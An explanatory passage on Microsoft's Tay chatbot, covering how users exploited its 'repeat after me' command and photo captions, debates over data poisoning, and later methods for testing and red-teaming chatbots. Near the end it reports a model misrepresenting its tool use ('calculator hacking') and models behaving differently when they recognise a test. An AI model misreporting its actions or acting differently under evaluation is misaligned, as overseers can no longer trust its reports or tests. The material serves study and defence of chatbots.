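Microsoft's staff spent hours deleting the worst tweets. Tay's answers also seemed to change on Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in the video-game industry that led to much online abuse. After a sustained effort to teach it that supporting Gamergate was good, Tay told one user "i think i do". It then began answering questions on the subject with one of a few almost identical messages condemning Gamergate and calling for equal treatment of all genders. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took these messages as a sign that the team had started to intervene.

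The repeated wording suggests that a person wrote the answer, but it does not show when. Staff may have added it that day, or it may have been one of Tay's original prepared responses, which some phrasings of the question failed to trigger. Either way, it affected Tay's replies on only one topic. Overnight, the game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of Gamergate supporters, posted a screenshot of Tay insulting her at another user's prompting.

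At about midnight, Tay posted "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx" and stopped tweeting. It had been online for almost 16 hours and had sent more than 96,000 tweets, an average of about 100 a minute. It had more than 50,000 followers by the next day, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Microsoft did not publish how many of the tweets were offensive, and the screenshots that circulated are not enough to tell how common such tweets were.

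The deletions continued on Thursday morning, when one tweet vanished while a Washington Post reporter was writing about it. Removing abuse from public view was the obvious thing to do, but it left outsiders to study the failure through screenshots. People had chosen these for their shock value, and they might not include the earlier conversation. Microsoft was in a better position because its policy allowed it to keep the conversations.

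### Three kinds of offensive output

Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets by writing "repeat after me" followed by a slogan or an insult, which Tay would then post. In one exchange reported by BuzzFeed News, a user tried to provoke an anti-Semitic remark, and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then told Tay to repeat the remark, and it did. Whatever made Tay avoid the subject in ordinary conversation evidently did not apply to text it was repeating. It remains disputed whether "repeat after me" was a programmed feature or a behavior Tay had learned.

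Dictated tweets are also poor evidence of what Tay had learned, because a program with no learned weights could produce them, just as ALICE could copy a user's words into a reply. But they do show that Tay could publish a stranger's text under Microsoft's name with little or no check on its content.

Tay's picture captions failed in another way. If a user sent a photograph, Tay could circle a face and write a message over it. This was harmless with most faces, but users soon tried it with Hitler's. A joke that would be friendly on a picture of the user's brother becomes praise on a picture of a dictator. A filter that checked only the caption could not detect the problem, because the offence comes from pairing the text with the picture. To prevent this, the software would have to recognise who was in the picture or refuse to caption faces it did not recognise.

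The same problem can occur in text. "I think i do" contains no offensive word, and its meaning depends entirely on the question. Zhou and colleagues, writing about XiaoIce, note that even "Yes" can give offence in some contexts. They add that this is true of completely deterministic software, so a developer can't remove the problem by making the replies predictable.

Tay also posted some offensive replies that no user had dictated. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism. On the first day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay for not saying whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, and Tay replied with a crude remark about sexual violence that named Swift. The reporter had done little to provoke the remark and doubted that a coordinated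 campaign could fully explain Tay's behavior.

Tay also contradicted itself, posting opposite opinions of Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, in one conversation. This makes it hard to describe the failure as a change in Tay's views, although many headlines did. A system that chooses its replies partly at random can easily produce both opinions without changing in between.

These undictated replies are the most interesting for a developer and the hardest to explain from outside. The offensive wording might have come from the original public data, from messages users sent that day, or from a new combination of harmless pieces, and a screenshot does not show which. Microsoft could have tested these possibilities by searching its data for the wording and by putting the same question to a copy of Tay saved before the launch, if it had one. An offensive answer from that copy would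 have shown that Tay could give one without the day's messages.

### Microsoft's explanations

Microsoft gave three explanations in two days. On 24 March it said that Tay was a machine-learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A fuller version of the statement added that these responses reflected the kinds of interactions some people were having with Tay. In its next statement, Microsoft instead blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

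The third explanation came on 25 March in a blog post by Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm. The post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), opens with an apology for Tay's offensive and hurtful tweets. Lee wrote that a coordinated attack by some people had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and that Microsoft would bring Tay back only once it was confident it could better anticipate such malicious intent.

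Lee also defended the preparation, saying that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. He gave no results, so outsiders could not judge how thorough this work had been. He said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", which is a different goal from finding out what a hostile user could make it do. Lee said the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this specific attack.

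He did not say what the oversight was. It could have been a repeat function without a filter, a decision to learn from unreviewed messages, a gap in the list of sensitive topics, or something else. These faults would need different fixes. A developer could switch off a repeat function in minutes, but fixing a model that had learned from thousands of abusive messages might require restoring an earlier copy and changing how it learned.

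Lee's account also treats the episode as a single attack on a single weakness. This fits the dictated tweets well but the remark about Gervais less well, unless users had earlier fed Tay the material for it. Lee does not distinguish between the two or explain whether Tay was updating itself from users' messages while online.

Software companies often withhold details of a weakness until they have repaired it, and Lee wrote that the repair was still under way. That justified withholding details in the first week, but not permanently. Lee apologized, identified a trigger and offered some general lessons, including that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". He didn't provide a timeline, a root cause that anyone else could check, or a description of the correction. By contrast, Anthropic's accounts of its own failures in 2025 and 2026 include dates and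 identify the faulty components.

### The accidental return

Tay came back on Wednesday 30 March, five days after Lee's promise. It posted a joke about smoking marijuana in front of the police, then began repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest". *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reports that Tay sent this message several times a second and swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. According to Know Your Meme, Tay sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. That is 280 a minute, nearly three times its average rate on the first day. Microsoft then made the account private and took Tay offline again.

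The repeated message looks like a standard notice for people who write too quickly. Meyer describes Tay as talking to itself as well as to several other accounts, which may be how the loop started. If Tay addressed a notice to its own account, the software could have treated it as a new incoming message and replied with another notice. That notice would also have arrived too soon after the last one, so the cycle would have continued indefinitely. This would also explain why so many people saw the messages. Twitter normally showed a reply only to people who followed both accounts, so all of Tay's followers could see its replies to itself.

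Microsoft did not confirm this mechanism, but it did explain why Tay was online. Gadgets 360's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* quotes a representative as saying that during testing Tay was "inadvertently activated on Twitter for a brief period of time". Some people suspected instead that hackers had taken over the account.

Tay's return was a failure of release control, the safeguards that determine which version of a program reaches the public and when. A copy of Tay that was still under repair could post to the real account, and it could have sent the same 4,200 tweets even if its training data had been perfectly clean. Microsoft had launched the 23 March version on purpose, so better release control would not have prevented that day's abuse.

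The usual precautions against such an accident take little effort. Developers can give the test copy a private account and keep the public account's password out of the test system, so that nobody can publish by mistake. They can also require a second person to approve a release. A limit on the number of posts, of the kind Sculley and colleagues recommended, could also have stopped the loop within seconds.

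The second failure is also weak evidence of whether Microsoft had fixed the first. Tay was online too briefly for anyone to repeat the earlier attacks systematically, and most of its posts repeated one stock message. Microsoft never brought Tay back, and in December 2016 it released a different chatbot, Zo.

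## Rival explanations of Tay's tweets

Microsoft never said what its "critical oversight" was, so outsiders tried to debug Tay from tweets, cached pages and screenshots. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) called it "near-impossible" to determine exactly what had gone wrong. Four explanations have persisted. Users may have poisoned a system that learned from them while it was online. A "repeat after me" function may have copied whatever people dictated, without learning anything. The offensive material may have been in Tay's data from the start. Or Microsoft may have released a design unfit for a platform known for harassment.

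Much of the disagreement is about what happened to a message after Tay received it. The software could have repeated the text and discarded it, or kept it for use with the same person. People who say that Twitter taught Tay racism usually mean that one person's abuse turned up in a stranger's conversation. For that to happen, the text would have to enter the replies or model weights that Tay used with everyone.

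### Poisoning by users

The poisoning explanation appears in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation. According to its Tay entry, as republished on the site PromptRiskDB, attackers coordinated to exploit a feedback loop. They repeatedly sent Tay racist and offensive language, partly through the "repeat after me" command, which skewed its dataset. Tay's algorithms then began to generate similar language, and Tay repeated it unprompted to "innocent users". The entry classes the skewed dataset as "persistence", MITRE's term for ways an attacker keeps a foothold in a system, such as leaving poisoned training data behind.

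If Tay learned to be offensive from its attackers, it should have sent offensive replies even to people who had never abused it. These replies should have become more common after the attackers arrived and continued after they left, and their wording should resemble what the attackers wrote. A copy of Tay saved before the launch should not produce them.

Another chatbot did behave this way. Its developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that it became "casually racist" a day or two after activation. Using the logs, the developer traced the bot's remarks about Asian people to messages from one especially hostile user. The developer left the bot running to see whether it would recover. Months later it was much better but still occasionally made racist remarks.

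Nobody outside Microsoft has traced one of Tay's replies to its source in this way. The ATLAS entry also may not be independent evidence. The year before MITRE created its catalogue, IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) stated that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. The article's example is the reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais, which has other possible explanations.

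### Dictation without learning

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, argues that Tay had learned nothing. In *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on his blog flyingpenguin, he describes how users dictated a tweet and then took a screenshot of only Tay's reply. He compares this to recording your own voice, playing it back and claiming that the tape recorder is alive.

If this explanation is right, every offensive tweet should follow a command in its thread and match the user's text word for word. Users who did not give the command should have received no offensive replies. Ottenheimer reported that dictation was "almost always" the cause in the tens of thousands of tweets he analysed. But he gave no count of the exceptions, and the examples he posted were a small sample that he called non-random.

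Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, searched 4chan for the origin of the trick. His blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), dates the first thread about Tay to 11 a.m., apparently Pacific time, since that matches the 2 p.m. Eastern reported elsewhere. For almost six hours, users goaded Tay more or less at random, and Thomas found no sign that they understood how it worked or had any lasting effect on it. At about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user discovered the trick by accident, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. If the times are right, the trick was public for only about four hours before Tay went offline.

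Thomas also tested whether dictation had poisoned Tay. He first wrote that Tay had added the dictated text to its language system and could reuse and remix the words later. He then searched for examples of later reuse, found none, and withdrew the claim. This is only moderate evidence against poisoning, because Microsoft had been deleting the worst tweets and a remixed phrase is harder to find than an exact copy.

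#### Where the command came from

Thomas thought that a programmer had written "repeat after me" as a rule. He argued that software designed to chat would not naturally learn to obey orders, and that engineers might have used the command for testing and forgotten to remove it. He therefore named poor quality assurance as the root cause. BuzzFeed News, however, described the function as one of Tay's games. If Microsoft meant the public to play it, the mistake was in deciding what the game should allow, and a search for leftover test code would not have found it.

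A reader's comment led Thomas to a more specific theory, that Tay used the software behind ALICE, a chatbot with hand-written rules, or something similar. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he bases this on rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this" that he found in an online copy of ALICE's rules. Ottenheimer called the result "scientific proof".

Thomas's own test gives reason to doubt that Tay's "repeat after me" rule came from ALICE. When he typed the phrase to a public version of ALICE, it answered with three dots. The rule he found online has ALICE decline to play word games. Only "repeat this" made ALICE copy the user's text. ALICE's rule for the phrase that Tay's users typed therefore did not produce Tay's behavior. Microsoft could have borrowed the rule and changed it, but a programmer could also have written a new one in a few lines. Tay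 plausibly had a hand-written command of some kind, but the link to ALICE remains a guess. Thomas acknowledged that he had not seen Tay's code, test results or procedures and might be wrong.

### Material that was there from the start

A third possibility is that the offensive replies were already in Tay's data before anyone spoke to it. In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher who writes as Smerity argued that Tay was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet" and might not have learned from its conversations at all. One of its wittier replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. Smerity believed that most of the replies that attracted attention, whether clever or offensive, were near-copies of earlier tweets.

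The duplicate shows that Tay could republish old text, but not how often this happened or whether the offensive replies had the same origin. This is because Smerity gave no count and the worked example was a joke. Someone with a full list of the replies that users had not dictated to Tay could check the claim by searching for each one in tweets from before 23 March.

Smerity guessed that Tay used a recurrent neural network, which composes a reply one word at a time from patterns in its training text. Google had published a model of this type that, after training on film and television subtitles, answered the question "what is immoral?" with "the fact that you have a child". A network can memorise and reproduce a sentence, but one would expect exact copies from software that looks up stored replies. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, describe Tay as searching stored conversations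 and ranking the possible answers, though their source is an account of its Chinese predecessor, XiaoIce. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, also called it a search engine, though this is weak evidence.

Software can also give offence by combining harmless words that often occur together, without any information about what the combination means. This explanation, usually called word association, predicts replies that are related to the question but confused or false. It also predicts similar confusion on harmless subjects, though few people would take screenshots of those replies.

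Whether Tay copied old text or combined words from it, a version saved before the launch should give the same kinds of reply. The rate of such replies should not depend on what users sent that day, except that hostile users ask more questions on dangerous subjects.

### A design that ignored known abuse

Caroline Sinders, who designed and tested chatbot software, argued in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016) that if people can teach a bot to be racist, its developers have designed it badly. She wrote that people test the limits of any new machine, just as players run into walls in video games, and that Twitter had a long history of harassment, especially of women. The game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay insulted, similarly wrote that designers who did not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed.

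Research supports Neff and Nagy's view that Microsoft could have expected abuse. They cite a 2001 study in which people talking to chatbots tended to dominate them, be rude to them and treat them as stupid. Later work found frequent swearing and sexual language.

Sinders's best evidence is that Tay had prepared answers about Eric Garner, while she found no similar protection for domestic violence, rape or Gamergate. If the design explanation is right, failures should cluster on subjects the developers did not prepare for, and hostile users who are blocked from using one method should find another. Tay's captions on photographs of Hitler fit this explanation because they did not involve the "repeat after me" command.

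The explanation's weakness is that it would fit almost any public failure. It can explain why Microsoft was unprepared for both dictation and captions, but a developer who accepted it still wouldn't know which component to repair first.

### What the tweets can and cannot show

In the most informative public thread, which appeared in BuzzFeed News, Tay declined to make an anti-Semitic remark and then posted it on command. Because the user and the subject stayed the same, the thread strongly supports the dictation explanation. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay absorbed such remarks and later repeated them on its own, but the thread does not show that. Evidence for it would be Tay making the same remark in a later conversation where nobody had dictated it.

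The reply linking Gervais to Hitler refutes the claim that users dictated everything. Thomas accepted that this was not a "repeat after me" reply. He thought Tay had filled a sentence pattern with associated words, and suggested that a question about whether Gervais was a Christian, rather than an atheist, might have produced a sentence about learning religion from Jesus. The pattern could just as well have come from an old tweet, or Tay could have picked up the link to Hitler from that day's messages. IEEE Spectrum chose the last explanation without ruling out the others.

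Tay's answer about the Holocaust is similarly ambiguous. According to New America, a user asked "Did the Holocaust happen?" and Tay replied "It was made up", with a clapping emoji. New America's explanation is that the software identified "Holocaust" as a noun and drew on whatever its data associated with that noun. Plenty of people had posted Holocaust denial online before Tay existed, and others probably sent it to Tay that day. But the reply doesn't mention the Holocaust, so it could also have been a stock answer to any question of the form "Did X happen?" A developer could check by asking Tay whether the Battle of Hastings happened. If Tay called that made up too, the reply was a stock answer that became offensive because of the question.

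The near-identical replies condemning Gamergate probably came from a hand-written rule. Thomas cited them as evidence that Tay had rules, but Sinders listed Gamergate among the subjects that had none. Both may have been right if staff added the rule during the day. The replies do not show whether the long effort to teach Tay to support Gamergate had worked, because a rule with a fixed answer would hide anything the rest of the system had learned about Gamergate.

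Tay was inconsistent about feminism, as it was about Caitlyn Jenner. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also written "i love feminism now". Insults should have become more frequent over time if users gradually taught Tay to be hostile, whereas a bot picking from a mixed collection of replies should have produced both praise and insults throughout the day. The Verge did not give the time of each tweet, so its examples cannot show which explanation is correct.

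### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Users could have dictated most of the worst tweets while the rest came from old data, and a more careful design could have prevented both. Even poisoning and dictation are compatible if Tay saved the text it repeated, and the ATLAS entry combines them. Walker had already combined them the day after the launch, blaming a badly conceived command but adding that Tay was programmed to learn from its conversations.

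The main disagreement is over whether the messages Tay received that day changed what it told other people. The ATLAS entry asserts that they did, Ottenheimer denies it, and Smerity thought it possible that Tay had no way to learn online. Ottenheimer's finding that users dictated almost all of the offensive tweets cannot settle this. If, for example, Tay posted 2,000 offensive tweets and users dictated 95 per cent of them, learning could still account for all, some or none of the other 100.

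The popular story that Tay learned racism in a day goes beyond the public evidence. Snopes wrote in *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) that Tay had proved "beyond the shadow of a doubt" that it could learn something. To establish that Tay learned racism, someone would need to show that it updated a shared store or shared weights during its 16 hours online, and that the update caused offensive replies it would not otherwise have given. Microsoft's first statement, that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns", supports the first point, since the company knew how Tay worked, but does not establish the second. It is safe to say that Tay published racist text within a day and that users dictated much of it, though Tay may also have learned some.

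### Records that would settle the matter

Microsoft could probably have resolved most of the dispute with a good log. For each tweet, the log would need to record the time, the conversation so far and whether the reply came from a rule, the repeat function, a search of stored text or a model composing new text. If Tay looked the reply up, the log would also need to identify the stored sentence and the date Tay acquired it. A single query could then separate the dictated tweets from the others, and the acquisition dates would show whether the rest came from old material or from that day's users.

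Outsiders had to work with an incomplete record of Tay's tweets. The bot sent more than 96,000 tweets on its first day and thousands more on 30 March, but Neff and Nagy put the account's total at about 93,000 by the end of April. These figures are approximate, and some of the missing tweets may have been Tay's repeated "You are too fast" messages. Even so, anyone who counted offensive tweets after the deletions would have missed many of the most relevant ones.

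A replay test would help where the log was incomplete. Microsoft would need copies of Tay's data and weights from before the launch and from the moment of shutdown. Engineers would ask both copies the questions about Gervais and the Holocaust from new accounts, without using the repeat command. They would have to ask each question many times, since Tay may have chosen among replies at random. If the earlier copy gave an offensive answer in 2 of 1,000 trials and the later copy in 20, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

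| Result of the replay | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Both copies give the offensive reply about equally often | Data or associations that existed before the launch |
| Only the copy from shutdown gives it | Something Tay took in that day |
| Neither copy gives it without the earlier conversation | The context of that conversation |
| Neither copy gives it without the original user's profile | Information that Tay stored about that user |
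| Neither copy gives it without the repeat command | Dictation |

Changes to the surrounding software could distort the results. If staff added a filter during the evening, it might hide what the later copy had learned and make Tay look unchanged. The engineers would therefore have to run both copies with the morning's filters and rules, then run both again with the evening's.

If only the later copy of Tay gave the offensive reply, Microsoft would still need to find out which messages were responsible. It could rebuild the later copy from the earlier one without the suspected attackers' messages, then ask the same questions again. It would have to leave out whole groups of similar messages rather than one at a time. For comparison, it could leave out an equal number of messages from ordinary users. If the offensive replies stopped only when the suspected attackers' messages were left out,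 Microsoft would have strong evidence of poisoning.

Publishing the training data would let other people do part of this work. New America recommends giving the public or an outside organisation access to such data, but warns that someone might identify the people behind anonymised messages. A company could reduce that risk by letting an outside investigator search the data without releasing it. The search would have to cover the replies Tay acquired while online as well as the original training set.

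### The dispute over blame

Microsoft mostly blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", but in the same statement, as quoted by Mind Matters (2018), it took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". These positions are consistent, because an attacker can be at fault for an attack and a developer for failing to prepare for it. Thomas's timeline suggests less coordination than Microsoft's wording does, since somebody found the command by accident and users of a public message board spread it within minutes. Microsoft would have needed to expect curious and malicious strangers to share their discoveries, as they ordinarily do online.

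Other people blamed society. The BBC's *Tay* said that Tay's views came from "nurture, not nature", and many Twitter users called Tay a mirror. The comparison works best if Tay learned from a wide range of people, since a dictated tweet reflects only one user, who chose the words because they were shocking. New America accepts the comparison but points out that Tay's design also affected what it tweeted. Microsoft selected and filtered the data, wrote some of the answers and decided where to release Tay, so the result could not be a neutral picture of humanity.

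Neff and Nagy studied how Twitter users assigned responsibility. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's actions and personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 under three hashtags related to the bot. They read the tweets for recurring themes, grouped them by wording and tone, and then compared their impressions to look for blind spots.

Neff and Nagy found two broad reactions to Tay. Some users treated Tay as a victim, a neutral technology that people had corrupted. They called it naive and blamed Twitter, the millennial generation or humanity in general. One asked why Microsoft should apologise when Tay had only shown what people found funny. Others treated Tay as a threat, a technology escaping human control. They compared it to the machines in the *Terminator* films or suspected a plan to study and exploit human weaknesses. Neff and Nagy found neither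 account fully satisfying.

Gina Neff and Peter Nagy proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for what happens when people act through a technology that also shapes what they can do. Tay's abusive conversations depended on both Twitter users and functions that Microsoft had built. They also depended on what people imagined Tay to be, since someone who takes a chatbot for a record of public opinion will ask it different questions from someone who takes it for a toy.

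The study is useful evidence of how people talked about Tay, but Neff and Nagy do not say how many tweets fell under each theme, and people who used the hashtags may not have been typical of Tay's users. They state that they did not aim to explain how Tay became antisocial, yet they also write that Tay's learning algorithms reproduced Twitter's racism and that much the same code had worked well in China. Their sample of users' opinions cannot support either claim. Similar code is also not enough to support the comparison with China, since the two bots could have differed in their data, filters and prepared answers.

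Blame was also hard to assign because Tay had several parts. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) notes that different people may design the components of an AI system in different places and at different times, without coordinating, and that the inner workings may remain secret. The person at Microsoft who wrote the repeat function may have assumed that somebody else would filter its output. Calling Tay a mirror or a monster does not describe that kind of ordinary organisational failure very well.

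### How the cause changes the repair

If the main fault was that users could dictate Tay's tweets, Microsoft could have switched off the repeat function or sent the repeated text through the same checks as every other reply. It could then have kept a regression test with many versions of the command, such as "say this" and "copy me". Restoring an earlier copy of Tay would not have helped, because the command would still have been there and users already knew about it.

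Poisoning calls for almost the opposite fix. Removing the command would have closed one route for new abuse but left the learned replies in place, as the developer of the hobby bot discovered. Microsoft would have had to stop the updates, restore a copy from before the attack, and screen new messages before Tay learned from them. Limiting each user's influence on the bot would also have helped, although a large group could still have got around the limit.

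A copy from before the launch would still contain the offensive material if it was already in the data. Microsoft could delete stored replies, but it would usually have to retrain learned weights. Smerity suggested removing anything about Hitler from the training text and adding a filter for swearing. That would have prevented the reply about Gervais, but not "It was made up", which contains no word a filter would be likely to catch. To stop that reply, the software would have to check it together with the question, or refuse the subject.

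Sinders's explanation implies that developers should start making changes before release. She wanted them to agree on how a bot should respond to racism, and to prepare for harassment as a normal use of the product. This could mean inviting hostile testers, choosing a smaller audience or keeping the bot off Twitter. These measures are more burdensome than removing a command, but they don't require developers to know in advance which trick users will find.

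Zo, Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, avoided politics and religion and would leave the conversation if a user kept pressing, according to IEEE Spectrum. Refusing a subject can prevent an offensive reply whether the cause is old data, new messages or a bad association. This makes refusal attractive to developers who are unsure of the cause, but it also means they can't tell from its success which explanation of Tay's tweets was right.

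## Testing before release and monitoring after it

Microsoft tested Tay before the launch and deleted offensive tweets after it, but neither prevented the scandal. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues that software which learns from the public places an extra "burden of care" on its developers. Ordinary software stays the same after release, and its developers can usually trace a reported error to the code, so companies can reasonably let early users find some of the errors. Learning software keeps changing, so the version that misbehaves may be one that nobody has tested.

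Miller and colleagues conclude that developers can't excuse a failure by saying they didn't expect it, because they should have expected surprises. They want developers to test such software on volunteers in a controlled setting, with oversight like that of the boards that approve university experiments on people. A limited release would follow, with a public warning that the software may behave unpredictably.

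The argument assumes that Tay learned from its users while online, which remains disputed. It is only slightly weaker if Tay did not, because a bot that repeats strangers' words also publishes text its developers have never seen.

### Could people have checked every tweet?

Miller and colleagues also claim that if people had monitored Tay during its first 24 hours, the public would have seen none of its offensive output. In their view, the attackers would not have known whether their tricks worked and would have lost their audience.

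Monitoring could have kept users from copying Tay's offensive tweets only if someone had approved each tweet before Tay posted it. Staff watching the public account could delete a tweet only after users had been able to copy it.

Tay sent about 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or 6,000 an hour. If a reviewer needed ten seconds per tweet, checking an hour's tweets would take nearly 17 hours of work, so Microsoft would have needed about 17 reviewers working at once, without breaks, to keep up. Covering the 16 hours in two eight-hour shifts would have taken about 34 people, and Microsoft could easily have paid them for a day.

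Ten seconds a tweet is optimistic, though, because a reviewer can't judge "i think i do" without reading the question, or a caption without recognising the face in the picture. At 30 seconds a tweet, the job would take 50 reviewers. Busier periods would also take more people. During the accidental relaunch, Tay posted 280 tweets a minute, which would have kept 47 reviewers busy even at ten seconds each.

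Reviewers also make mistakes. If 1,000 of the tweets were offensive and the reviewers caught 99 per cent of them, ten would still have gone out, and a screenshot of just one can produce a headline. Review would also have delayed replies from a bot whose main attraction was quick conversation.

Reviewing replies before posting them is practical for a small trial, and Microsoft could have run such a trial, but it is impractical for a large service. A chatbot with a million conversations a day and five replies in each would need about 580 reviewers on duty around the clock. Developers of such a service have to find most failures before release, or use software to decide which replies a person should review.

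### Why clean tests prove little

Suppose a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and its developers test it with 1,000 conversations chosen at random. The probability that they see no failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the released chatbot has a million conversations a day, the failure will occur about 100 times a day. The developers would need about 30,000 test conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure before release, and someone would have to check every conversation.

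Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general form of this problem. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular language models answer billions a day. Each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure among n queries is:

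1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, a test with 1,000 queries will reveal a failure only about 1 per cent of the time, while a million queries are practically certain to produce at least one. The test can miss such failures even if its queries are perfectly typical of what users will ask.

Many developers test each query once and record a pass or a fail. But a model that refuses a request nearly every time may still comply occasionally, so Jones and colleagues sample many answers to each query and estimate how often it fails. This gives developers some warning about queries that passed a single test by luck.

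Hostile users make even these calculations optimistic, because they search for inputs that cause failures and share them, rather than picking conversations at random. Instructions for Tay's "repeat after me" trick apparently reached 4chan within minutes of its discovery. After that, the chance of an offensive tweet depended mostly on whether the user wanted one. If 1,000 people each use a published trick ten times in a day, they produce 10,000 bad outputs, compared with the 100 developers would have predicted from the random failure rate.

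### Tests that look for trouble

Developers can get more out of a limited number of tests by aiming them at likely weaknesses. A behavioural test suite is a set of inputs that check particular abilities without examining how the model works inside. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version called CheckList, adapted from software testing. A tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as understanding negation or coping with typing errors, and writes up to three types of test for each.

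A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers. An invariance test changes a detail that should not affect the answer. A directional test makes a change that should push the answer one way, or at least not the other. Ribeiro and colleagues tried all three on commercial models that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Google's model had these results:

| Type of test | Example | Failure rate |
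|---|---|---:|
| Minimum functionality | Sentences such as "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Replacing one place name with another should not change the answer | 20.8% |
| Directional | Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive | 34.6% |

The testers used software to generate sentences from templates. The template for "I didn't love the food", for example, has slots for the negation, the verb and the thing being judged, and the software fills them with every combination from prepared lists. Varying the wording matters because a model may handle "didn't" correctly but not "can't say I".

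The suite also revealed faults that a good overall score had hidden. BERT, a research model, got 92.7 per cent of a standard test set right but misjudged 84.8 per cent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". At the kettle shop, a template beginning "Thanks for nothing" would reveal the classifier's problem with sarcasm, which barely shows up among 1,000 ordinary emails.

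In one trial, the team behind a commercial model used CheckList and found new bugs, although they had tested the model extensively and customers were already using it. In another, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who did not.

The failure rates in the table are for 2019 models tested on invented sentences. The 76.4 per cent figure for Google is therefore not the rate at which its customers got wrong answers. A suite of this kind can show that a weakness exists, but not how often users will encounter it.

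Invariance and directional tests are especially useful for chatbots because developers do not have to specify a correct answer. Microsoft's developers could have asked Tay the same question about several nationalities and compared how rude the replies were. But test suites miss problems that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's did in 2025 when its model GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke a failure and change their approach according to how the system responds, instead of working through a fixed list of tests. An engineer quoted in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* described a closed test of a customer-service chatbot in which staff pretend to be customers, "say all sorts of offensive things", and see whether the bot swears back.

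Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red teaming as a step beyond safety tests of the model, because testers imitate real attacks on the entire product. Tay's repeat command and picture captions may both have been part of the surrounding software, in which case testing only the learned model would have missed them.

Microsoft also accepts that some scepticism about red teaming is healthy. A red team can prove that a failure is possible but can't rule out others, because it may have lacked the time or imagination to find them. Twenty testers working for a week have 800 hours. If 50,000 people each try a public chatbot for one minute on its first day, they use it for about 833 hours in total, and some of them will have ideas that the testers did not.

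### Replaying real conversations

Neither method gives a good estimate of how often a failure will occur in ordinary use, because testers choose inputs that are likely to cause trouble. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to estimate this before release. They removed identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations and compared the results.

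The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Where the rate of a category of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which had caused trouble for earlier models, were right 54 per cent of the time on the same categories, little better than chance. Those prompts covered only banned content, but the replays also covered other kinds of misbehaviour, and were right 84 per cent of the time overall.

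Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared predictions from the replays with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The replays were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average, mainly because many rates had barely changed. Replaying conversations is therefore most useful when a new model behaves quite differently from the old one, which is also when its developers most need a warning.

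The worst error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the software used for the replays and the software in the live product. Developers can expect similar errors when they test a model outside the software it normally runs in.

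Realistic conversations are also harder to identify as tests, which matters because language models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of the replays.

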